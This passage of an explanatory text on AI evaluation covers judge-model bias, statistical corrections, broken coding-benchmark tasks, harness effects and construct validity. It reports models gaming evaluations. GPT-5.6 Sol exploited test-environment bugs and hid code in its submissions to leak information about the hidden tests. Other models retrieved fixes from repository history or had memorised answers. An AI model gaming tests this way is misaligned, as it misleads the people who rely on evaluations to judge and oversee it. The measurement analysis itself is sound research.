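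The bathroom scale in the previous section is an imperfect comparison. A scale that reads two kilos heavy does so at every weight, but when a judge has fixed error rates, the error in a model's score depends on the model's true pass rate. A better model produces more good outputs that the judge can wrongly reject and fewer bad ones that it can wrongly accept. This judge overrates models whose true pass rate is below two thirds and underrates those above it, so the expected gap between two models' scores is smaller than the true gap. As long as $J$ is positive, the better model still has the higher expected score.

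The shrinkage makes real gains harder to detect. At pass rates near 50%, a gain that has shrunk to 70% of its size takes about twice as many tasks to detect as reliably. When the judge and the raters accept the same share of outputs, kappa equals the shrinkage factor $J$ (taking the raters' labels as the truth). The judge with 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.53 would then shrink a 10-point gain to 5.3 points.

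Shrinkage preserves the direction of a gain, but *differential error*, where the judge's error rates differ between the models, can reverse it. For example, if B's wrong answers are more persuasive, the judge's specificity might fall to 0.7 for B while its sensitivity stays at 0.9.

| | True pass rate | $Se$ | $Sp$ | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 55.0% |
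| B, same error rates | 55% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 58.5% |
| B, more persuasive wrong answers | 48% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 58.8% |

In the last row B is two points worse than A and appears 3.8 points better. The company would see almost the same score as in the row above, where B really did improve by five points. Write $\Delta Se$ and $\Delta Sp$ for the change in each rate from A to B. Then

$$q_B-q_A=J_A(p_B-p_A)+p_B\,\Delta Se-(1-p_B)\,\Delta Sp.$$

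In the last row, the true decline contributes −1.4 points and the lower specificity contributes +5.2 points. Conversely, if B truly improves from 50% to 55% but its mistakes become easier to spot, a rise of about 8 points in specificity cancels the whole measured gain.

The weights $p_B$ and $1-p_B$ determine which of the judge's errors matter most. If a model fails most of its tasks, the judge's errors on wrong answers matter most. If it solves 95% of them, a change in specificity has little effect, but a small change in how often the judge rejects correct answers can outweigh a real gain.

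### Errors that depend on the model

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of reversal. The experiment compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key showed which answers were correct. Each judge read a model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and assessed whether it led to the right answer.

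On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, so Gemma 3 led by 4.8 points. The judge, Mistral Large, gave them 69.9% and 82.6%, which put Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 points. The 95% interval for that difference was −17.3 to −7.9 points, so someone who looked only at the judge's scores would have wrongly concluded, with high confidence, that Qwen was more accurate.

Mistral Large accepted about 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Its specificity was poor for both, at 40% and 35%. Putting these rates into the formula predicts a deficit of about 16 points, which is reasonably close to the observed one given that the rates come from a separate set of questions. The deficit therefore came mostly from rejecting Gemma 3's correct answers, and persuasive wrong answers contributed little. A company that checked only how often the evaluator accepted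 wrong answers would have missed the problem.

Many researchers have tested whether judges favour their own outputs. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a significant bias of this kind in GPT-4. They also found that models rated text with low *perplexity*, meaning text to which the model assigns a high probability, more highly than people did, whether or not the model had written it. If low perplexity is the cause, a judge could also favour another model that writes in a similar style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists other suspected factors, including a model's ability to recognise its own writing, and investigates the effects of style and of the data used in later stages of training.

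A judge can also favour models related to it. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images and text, found that the judge was biased towards the other model in nine of twelve pairings of different models built on Qwen. Every judge also favoured its own outputs, though GPT-4o did so only slightly.

But judges don't consistently favor their own answers or models from their own family. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. The differences ranged from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some judges rated their own answers lower than other judges did. The comparison can't show which ratings were right. In Fiedler's biology test, the second judge was Gemma 4 31B, from the same family as Gemma 3, yet it scored Gemma 3 below Qwen, by 11.5 points. A company therefore can't correct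 for self-preference by subtracting a standard amount, and needs to measure how its own judge treats the models it is comparing.

These errors matter most when the models are close. A bias of four points would hardly matter between models 20 points apart, but it can reverse the order of two models that are nearly tied. On Fiedler's mathematics questions, the true difference was 0.3 points in favour of Gemma 3, but both judges scored Gemma 3 lower, by 4.6 and 3.8 points, and both intervals excluded zero. This happened even though the judges were much better here than in biology and the differences in $J$ between the models were small enough to be due to chance.

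Gains can be even harder to detect when the evaluator judges preferences. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers for which human preferences were available, and matched the human choice 68.34% of the time. If its errors were equally common in both directions, $J$ would be about 0.37. A 5-point difference in how often people prefer a model would then appear as 1.8 points, and distinguishing it from chance would take roughly seven times as many comparisons as with an error-free evaluator.

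A ranking can hide evaluator errors. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined a popular benchmark scored by AI judges and found that many judges didn't follow the scoring criteria. It argues that converting their verdicts into Elo-style ratings, as in chess, produces neat rankings that can fail to reflect real preferences.

### Undoing the errors with known rates

If the company knows $Se$ and $Sp$, it can solve the formula for $p$:

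$$\hat p=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

This is the *Rogan–Gladen* correction, a 1978 method developed in medical screening to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. For model A above, it gives (0.55 − 0.2)/0.7 = 50%, which is the true rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to AI judges. People label a sample of outputs, called the *calibration set*, and comparing the judge's verdicts with these labels gives estimates of $Se$ and $Sp$. The confidence interval must account for the uncertainty in these estimates as well as in $q$. In simulations with 1,000 test items and a calibration set of 200, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw judge scores almost never contained it, except near the few pass rates where the judge's two kinds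 of error cancel.

The correction divides by $J$, which enlarges the random error along with the signal. When Lee and colleagues corrected the win rates of six chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. For all seven judges they tested on this benchmark, using the human labels directly would have been better. Their formula implies that even with unlimited verdicts and a true pass rate of 50%, the most favourable case, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85% on both for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

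The main assumption is that $Se$ and $Sp$ are the same for the labelled outputs and the new ones. A 2026 study of peer review, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, states this assumption. It used an AI judge to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, estimated a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% from 164 labelled pairs, and applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. The correction could be inaccurate if the judge recognised similarities more reliably between some kinds of reviewer than others.

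Differential error breaks this assumption when models are compared. Suppose the company measures the judge's rates on A's patches and uses them to correct B's score too. B's observed 58.8% becomes (0.588 − 0.2)/0.7, or 55.4%. The apparent gain grows from 3.8 points to 5.4, although B is actually two points worse. With B's own rates, the corrected score would be (0.588 − 0.3)/0.6, or 48%. The same thing happened in Fiedler's biology test, where correcting both models with rates measured on Qwen's answers turned a false deficit of 12.7 points into one of 33.0.

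Measuring the rates separately for each model removes this bias but may make the estimate too imprecise to be useful. In biology, $J$ for Gemma 3 was only 0.09, so the correction multiplied any random error by more than ten. The resulting interval for the difference between the models ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's $J$ and the difference between the two values before trusting a corrected comparison, but treats these only as warning signs. They can miss a problem, as in mathematics, where the difference in $J$ looked harmless but the shared correction still made the comparison worse.

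The method also fails when the judge is too weak. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a judge better than random guessing, since otherwise $J$ is zero or negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions and caught about a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one batch, it flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The observed defect rate for that batch is zero, so the corrected rate is zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

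### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach, *prediction-powered inference*, doesn't need $Se$ or $Sp$. It takes the judge's average over a large set of outputs and subtracts the judge's average error on a small labelled sample. Suppose A and B each produce 10,000 patches, and the judge accepts 55.0% of A's and 58.8% of B's. Engineers then test 500 randomly chosen patches from each model. The judge accepts 280 of A's 500, but only 255 of the 500 work, so it overstates A's success rate by 5 points and the corrected estimate is 50%. It accepts 290 of B's 500, but only 236 of the 500 work, so it overstates B's success rate by 10.8 points and the corrected estimate is 48%. This method doesn't assume that the judge treats the two models alike, because it measures the judge's error on each one separately.

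Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this method with Rogan–Gladen. They also describe a refinement, *PPI++*, with the formula

$$\hat p=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar q_{\text{all}}-\bar q_{\text{lab}}),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the share of good outputs in the labelled sample, $\bar q_{\text{lab}}$ is the judge's pass rate on that sample and $\bar q_{\text{all}}$ is its pass rate on the large set. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the basic method and $\lambda=0$ ignores the judge. The analyst chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a useless judge gets almost no weight, whereas Rogan–Gladen would divide by a number close to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples even the basic version has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen.

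The saving in labels can still be modest. In the example with 500 patches per model, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points with the judge and about 3.2 points from the engineers' labels alone. The correction removes the apparent evidence that B is better, but both standard errors are too large to establish that B is two points worse.

Prediction-powered inference works with any pattern of judge errors, but it requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the ones being scored. Suppose the engineers had instead labelled an older set of harder bugs, where a model fixed 30%. With $Se=0.9$ and $Sp=0.8$, the judge would have accepted 41% of these, an excess of 11 points. On new bugs where the true rate is 60%, the same judge accepts 62%. Subtracting 11 points gives 51%, which is 9 points too low, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 60%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen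 because it remains valid when the share of good outputs changes, provided the judge's error rates stay fixed. When comparing two models, it seems safer to label a fresh random sample from each, since differential error is the main danger.

Fiedler's results support the same conclusion. This table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The Rogan–Gladen column uses Qwen's error rates for both models, and the PPI++ column uses labels from each model.

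| Subject | True difference | Raw judge scores | Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

PPI++ is closest to the truth in three subjects. In law the raw scores are closest because the judge overrated both models by nearly the same amount, but nobody could have known that without labels. In biology PPI++ gets the direction right but makes the lead three times too large, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) just misses the true value. An unbiased method is right on average over many random samples, but any one estimate can be wrong. When the judge is this poor, the estimate depends almost entirely on the labelled questions, and those probably happened to suit Gemma 3.

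Ranking many models is harder still. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) ranked models by prediction-powered inference with labels for 5% of the data. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.77 on GPQA (difficult science questions) and 0.79 on Omni-MATH (competition mathematics), so the order was roughly right. Most of these methods also assume that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results. That assumption fails if a team keeps requesting human votes for whichever models look closest so far. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for that situation.

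Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference both assume the trusted labels are correct. If the engineers only read the patches and are misled by the same notes that misled the judge, their labels will repeat its mistakes, and the estimate of the judge's error will be too low. Collecting more such labels would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

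## Wrong answer keys, faulty tests and disputed scoring rules

The best-known programming benchmarks score a patch by running tests on the code and ignoring the model's description of it. This makes them harder to mislead than an evaluator who only reads the patch, but their results shouldn't be assumed correct when checking other evaluators. People usually wrote these tests for a different purpose, and during 2026 several teams went through them task by task and found many that fail good patches or pass bad ones.

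### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses reports of bugs that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and its patch must pass the project's own tests, which the model cannot see. The programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that works just as well can fail them.

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considered the remaining error rate relatively low. Developers routinely quoted Verified scores when they launched a model.

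By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the remaining failures. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's older models, hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or the description for at least 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82.

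In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests require details that the task description doesn't mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour beyond what the description covers. For example, one original fix dealt with three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

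OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT‑5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them needs an `edit_only` parameter, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the project the task came from, had added this parameter around version 4.1. When OpenAI probed models from three developers, including its own, each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

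### SWE-bench Pro

The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made five months earlier. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

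In one review, AI agents with access to each project's code repeatedly ran the tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%. The kinds of fault the two reviews identified overlapped in 74% of cases. The engineers' most common label was not "not broken" for any of the 286 tasks, so the 37 they did not count as broken presumably had milder faults.

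OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds:

| Fault | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Working patches fail over details that the prompt doesn't specify |
| Underspecified prompt | Patches fail for lacking something that the tests demand and the prompt omits |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete fixes pass |
| Misleading prompt | Patches that do what the prompt says fail |

In one task, the prompt shows lines of text that begin with a single space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly gets no credit.

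Low-coverage tests reduce the benchmark's specificity by letting wrong solutions pass, while the other faults mostly reduce its sensitivity by failing correct ones. The reviews differed most over low coverage, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The true share could be higher than either figure, because the filter selected tasks for closer review partly from traces of failure, and lax tests produce passes.

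### What a pass on a broken task means

If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken, the 531 sound ones make up 72.6% of the benchmark. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105.

Some of these passes may come from lax tests. A tool called SWE-ABS writes additional tests for SWE-bench Verified, partly by generating plausible but wrong patches and looking for tests that catch them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20%. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) notes that all 30 leading submissions changed rank as a result. The 20% figure is reliable only if the new tests are fair, and strengthening a test can easily make it too strict.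 Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS developers found 53 tasks where the tests they had added required behaviour specific to the original fix, and they revised or removed those tests.

When a model passes an overly strict test, its patch probably works, but the model has met a requirement that nobody told it about. It may have guessed the requirement from conventions in the surrounding code, which is a real programming skill. It may also have remembered the original fix from training, like GPT‑5.2 with `edit_only`, or looked it up during the test. Looking it up can be simple because the fix is a later entry in the repository's change history. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the usual precautions of cutting off network access and deleting all history after the date of the bug report.

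These precautions can lower a score substantially. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog and so not the strongest source, relays an analysis of SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. With the history sealed and internet access restricted, the model's score dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but only 14 points disappeared, so the model could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix.

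The broken tasks can't account for most of the 57-point rise on SWE-bench Pro. In the least favourable case, the later model passed all 200 broken tasks and the earlier one passed none. The later model would then have passed 387 of the 531 sound tasks and the earlier one 170, a gain of 41 points. With 249 broken tasks, the same calculation gives 35 points. Leaked solutions could have inflated the scores on sound tasks as well, however. A two-point lead between current models is only about 15 tasks, and a difference in how often the models guess or remember hidden requirements could easily produce it.

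Replacing one benchmark in an index can change which model ranks first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the project history. OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. After the change, its index score rose from 65 to 76, overtaking Claude Opus 4.8 at 73.

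### How many tasks are broken?

Later audits of the same 731 tasks flag very different numbers of them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes a revised benchmark that collects 119 publicly reported problem tasks (16%) and changes 102 of them. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) had a language model score the quality of each task's tests from 0 to 100 and excluded 270 tasks (37%) using a threshold of 80. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 tasks (66%), leaving 642.

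These figures don't really contradict each other. A team that is already rewriting a benchmark will fix a vague sentence that would never have changed a verdict, whereas OpenAI was looking for faults serious enough to make a result meaningless. A claim like "30% of the tasks are broken" therefore depends on how serious a fault must be to count, and auditors can reasonably disagree about that. DeepSWE, whose developers wrote its prompts from scratch, is another example. *SWEPatchTest* kept 110 of its 113 tasks, while *TestJack* (2026) classed 29 of the 113 prompts as underspecified. *TestJack* counts a prompt as underspecified if it omits a requirement that most of the successful models also skipped.

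*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) sets a higher standard of proof. It counts a test as too strict only if someone can produce a concrete alternative fix that the test rejects. The paper applies this standard to 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used for training, and still finds such tests in 1,091 of them. An example that anyone can run is much better evidence than an opinion, but someone has to decide that the alternative fix is correct. Two AI models and their coding agents made that decision, and they disagreed about 128 of the 1,091 tasks.

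### Auditing only the failures

OpenAI chose the 138 Verified tasks because o3 often failed them. This is an efficient way to find faults, but the 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. Across the whole benchmark, at least 16% of tasks are faulty, counting the 82 found here and none of the 362 that the audit did not examine. Checking tasks that models fail will also mostly find tests that are too strict. SWE-ABS started from patches that had passed and found tests that were too lax.

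The bias gets worse if the auditor then corrects the scores. Suppose models A and B attempt the same 100 tasks, of which 80 are sound and 20 are broken. Each passes 60 of the sound tasks and 10 of the broken ones, so both score 70%. An auditor who examines only A's failures finds 10 broken tasks and removes them. A now has 70 passes out of 90, or 77.8%. If B passed five of the removed tasks, it now has 65 out of 90, or 72.2%. The audit has created a gap of more than five points between two equal models, even though every task it removed was broken. Removing all 20 broken tasks would have given both models 75%.

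A similar problem may have affected a large audit of physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited physicists to check questions in their own subfields. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol had got wrong in every attempt. One of the four was the 202-question physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. The physicists reviewed 98 of its questions and excluded 86 because the reference answer was wrong or the question was ill-posed. Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

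Most of that rise follows almost automatically from removing questions. Sol's 47.3% is equivalent to about 95 correct answers. If it had earned nothing on the 86 excluded questions, removing them would by itself have raised the score to 82%. Sol's lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also grew, from 0.3 points to 3.0. This is consistent with the invented example, but the change is too small to prove anything. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores come from different sets of questions. They add that Sol often solved excluded questions correctly but was marked wrong because the reference answer was incorrect.

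Their work on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter problems, avoids the bias because the physicists checked every question regardless of Sol's answer. They repaired 29 and excluded one, and Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. So even an audit that isn't selective can find that flawed questions greatly understated a model's ability.

On PHYBench, a third benchmark in the audit, the main problem was the answer-checking program. It gave Sol zero for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the answer key had the equivalent expression $\sqrt{6}P/18$. Of the 56 failures that the physicists reviewed, 40 were similar checking errors and only three were Sol's own mistakes. Before the audit, Sol was last of three models with 26.5%, 20 points behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference largely due to notation. After the audit, with a different grader and 13 questions removed, Sol was first with 90.2% and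 Gemini had 89.9%.

### FrontierMath and the auditors' interests

Correcting a benchmark doesn't always change how models rank. FrontierMath is a set of original research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a major revision on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4, the hardest part, the revision affected 19 of the original 50. Scores went up but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a short digest of Epoch's announcements.

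One plausible explanation is that a model will almost never match a wrong answer in a mathematics answer key by accident, so each error lowers every capable model's score by about the same amount. (Accidental matches are more likely on multiple-choice tests, and in December 2026 EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reported faulty keys in one of the best known.) A near-perfect score on a benchmark with many wrong answers in its key should therefore worry people, since the model must have got those answers from somewhere. OpenAI reported 98% on Tier 4 for GPT‑6 Astra in September 2026, a score that would have pointed to a leak on the uncorrected problems.

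OpenAI has a stake in these benchmarks. It funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. It also sells models that SWE-bench Pro ranks, and one of them had scored poorly on it in Artificial Analysis's index shortly before the audit. A company is likely to look harder for faults in a test that makes its products look bad. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, lists misaligned incentives among the systemic flaws of benchmarking. However, the Verified audit reported that OpenAI's own GPT‑5.2 had memorised answers.

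Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks but not the labels for each task, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI mostly rejected tasks that its own models failed. *SWEPatchTest* and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran their own checks and objected to more tasks than OpenAI did. Their results make it fairly safe to believe that SWE-bench Pro has serious problems, but they don't confirm OpenAI's choice of which tasks to reject.

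### When a model cheats

Even with sound tasks and correct tests, someone has to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this decision when it evaluated GPT‑5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task ruled out. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

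METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The usual rule counts attempts in which Sol cheated as failures. This is a sensible measure of what Sol will accomplish while following instructions, but it probably underestimates what Sol can do, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes treats finding the answer as doing the work. Discarding them removes more data from some tasks than from others, because Sol's cheating wasn't spread evenly. Without those attempts, METR had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval extends to more than five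 years of full-time work.

The choice determines whether Sol looks like progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

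Models differ greatly in how readily they take shortcuts, so any rule for counting shortcuts favours some models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on a test by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

### The software around the model

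To play a game or edit a program, a model needs a *harness*, the software that passes it information, carries out its actions and manages what it remembers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports the model's results with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

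| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scores higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Effort makes an enormous difference in one column and hardly any in the other. The effect of one setting therefore depends on the others, and no fixed correction will convert one kind of score into the other.

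OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with GPT‑5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Retaining its reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

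When Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it did so too, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, which is still a huge gain of 55 points over Sol. The other 37 points of the apparent gain came from changing the harness.

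ARC Prize regards one harness as a test of how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the other as a test of how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Customers who use Astra through OpenAI's own products get those features, so the second test is closer to their experience. A uniform harness may also be unfair, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and discarding that reasoning could hurt them more than models that rely on it less.

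Less obvious settings can also affect scores. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the hardware it used because infrastructure may change the results, and the team checked its set-up by reproducing OpenAI's published figures for GPT‑5.4. The harness can even reverse a ranking. ShellBench tests models on everyday tasks with emails, calendars and receipts. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on it in a harness called Pi but lost in Anthropic's Claude Code, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. One of Meta's models scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, a larger difference than most developers claim between one version of a model and the next.

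## From a benchmark score to a claim about ability

Suppose the tests pass every working patch and fail every other one, and everybody agrees on one harness. The bug-fixing company runs versions A and B of its model on 200 bug reports. A fixes 110 bugs and B fixes 130. B fixed more of these bugs, but the company will want to announce that B is a better programmer, which is a much broader claim and could still be false.

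The 200 reports might all come from a dozen Python projects, and B might be no better than A at Java. Programmers also design new systems, which the bug reports don't test. Psychologists call this *construct underrepresentation*, meaning a test misses part of what it should measure. A score can also depend on factors unrelated to programming ability, which they call *construct irrelevance*. For example, B might have been trained on some of the fixes, follow instructions about the format of a patch more closely, or behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that irrelevant factors are hard to detect because they can push a score up or down.

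### Two accounts of validity

A *construct* is a quality, such as programming ability or openness to experience, that people infer from behaviour because they can't observe it directly. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955. They wanted a theory that connects the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe, so that researchers could check whether test scores match its predictions. For instance, people should probably score higher on an anxiety test just before an exam than a week after it.

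Later writers disagreed about what validity is a property of. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that it is a property of the instrument. On their view, a test of an ability is valid if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid in this sense because heat makes the liquid rise, even if no one has ever argued that it is valid. Michael Kane instead applies validity to the interpretation of a score. The company's 20 extra fixes may support "B fixes more bugs in projects like these" but not "B is a better programmer", so on Kane's account it makes little sense to ask whether the benchmark is valid without saying for which claim.

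The two accounts can lead to different conclusions. If language models have no single reasoning ability, no test of reasoning can be valid in Borsboom's sense, however carefully someone builds it. Kane could still accept a claim about which kinds of problem a model solves. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the accounts as complementary, since Borsboom's explains what it means for a test to measure something and Kane's explains how to find out whether it does. They adopt Kane's, which suits claims of progress because such claims usually go wrong by being broader than the evidence. But for any measured gain, it is still worth asking Borsboom's question of whether a difference in ability caused the difference in scores.

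### Three inferences from a score

The formula $M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$ from the second section does not specify which assumptions $A$ an inference $I$ needs. Freiesleben and Zezulka call these assumptions validity conditions. Their four steps begin with stating the inference and end with narrowing it to fit the evidence. The researcher then validates the narrower inference in the same way.

They divide the inference into smaller ones that recur in many studies, so that the conditions don't have to be worked out again for every benchmark. Three of these smaller inferences lead from a score to an ability.

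| Inference | What it claims | Sufficient conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The score or rank holds for new tasks of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, come as random draws from one population, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It also holds on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data, and scores under one metric are informative about scores under others |
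| Conceptualization | It also holds for the task in general | The benchmark problem captures the essential aspects of the task, the data represent the relevant classes, and the metric reflects success at the task |

For the company, generalization means using results on the 200 reports to draw conclusions about other reports from the same projects. Extrapolation means drawing conclusions about bugs in other languages, or about results under other ways of scoring patches. Conceptualization means drawing conclusions about the ability to fix bugs. A claim about programming ability would need a benchmark that tests much more than bug fixing. Collecting 20,000 reports from the same projects would help only with generalization, the only one of the three that ordinary statistics covers.

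The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, models can depend on the test data to some extent if the test set is large enough to make up for it. The conditions also accumulate, so a claim about an ability must meet all the conditions for a claim about new tasks, plus others. Deciding what to do with the score is a further inference. To replace A with B, the company would also have to consider what its customers value, whether some would get worse results, and what side effects the switch might have.

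### ImageNet and progress in image classification

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this to ImageNet, the photograph collection whose model rankings held up on new test pictures. In the yearly contest based on it, the reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points. Researchers took results like these as evidence of progress in image classification generally.

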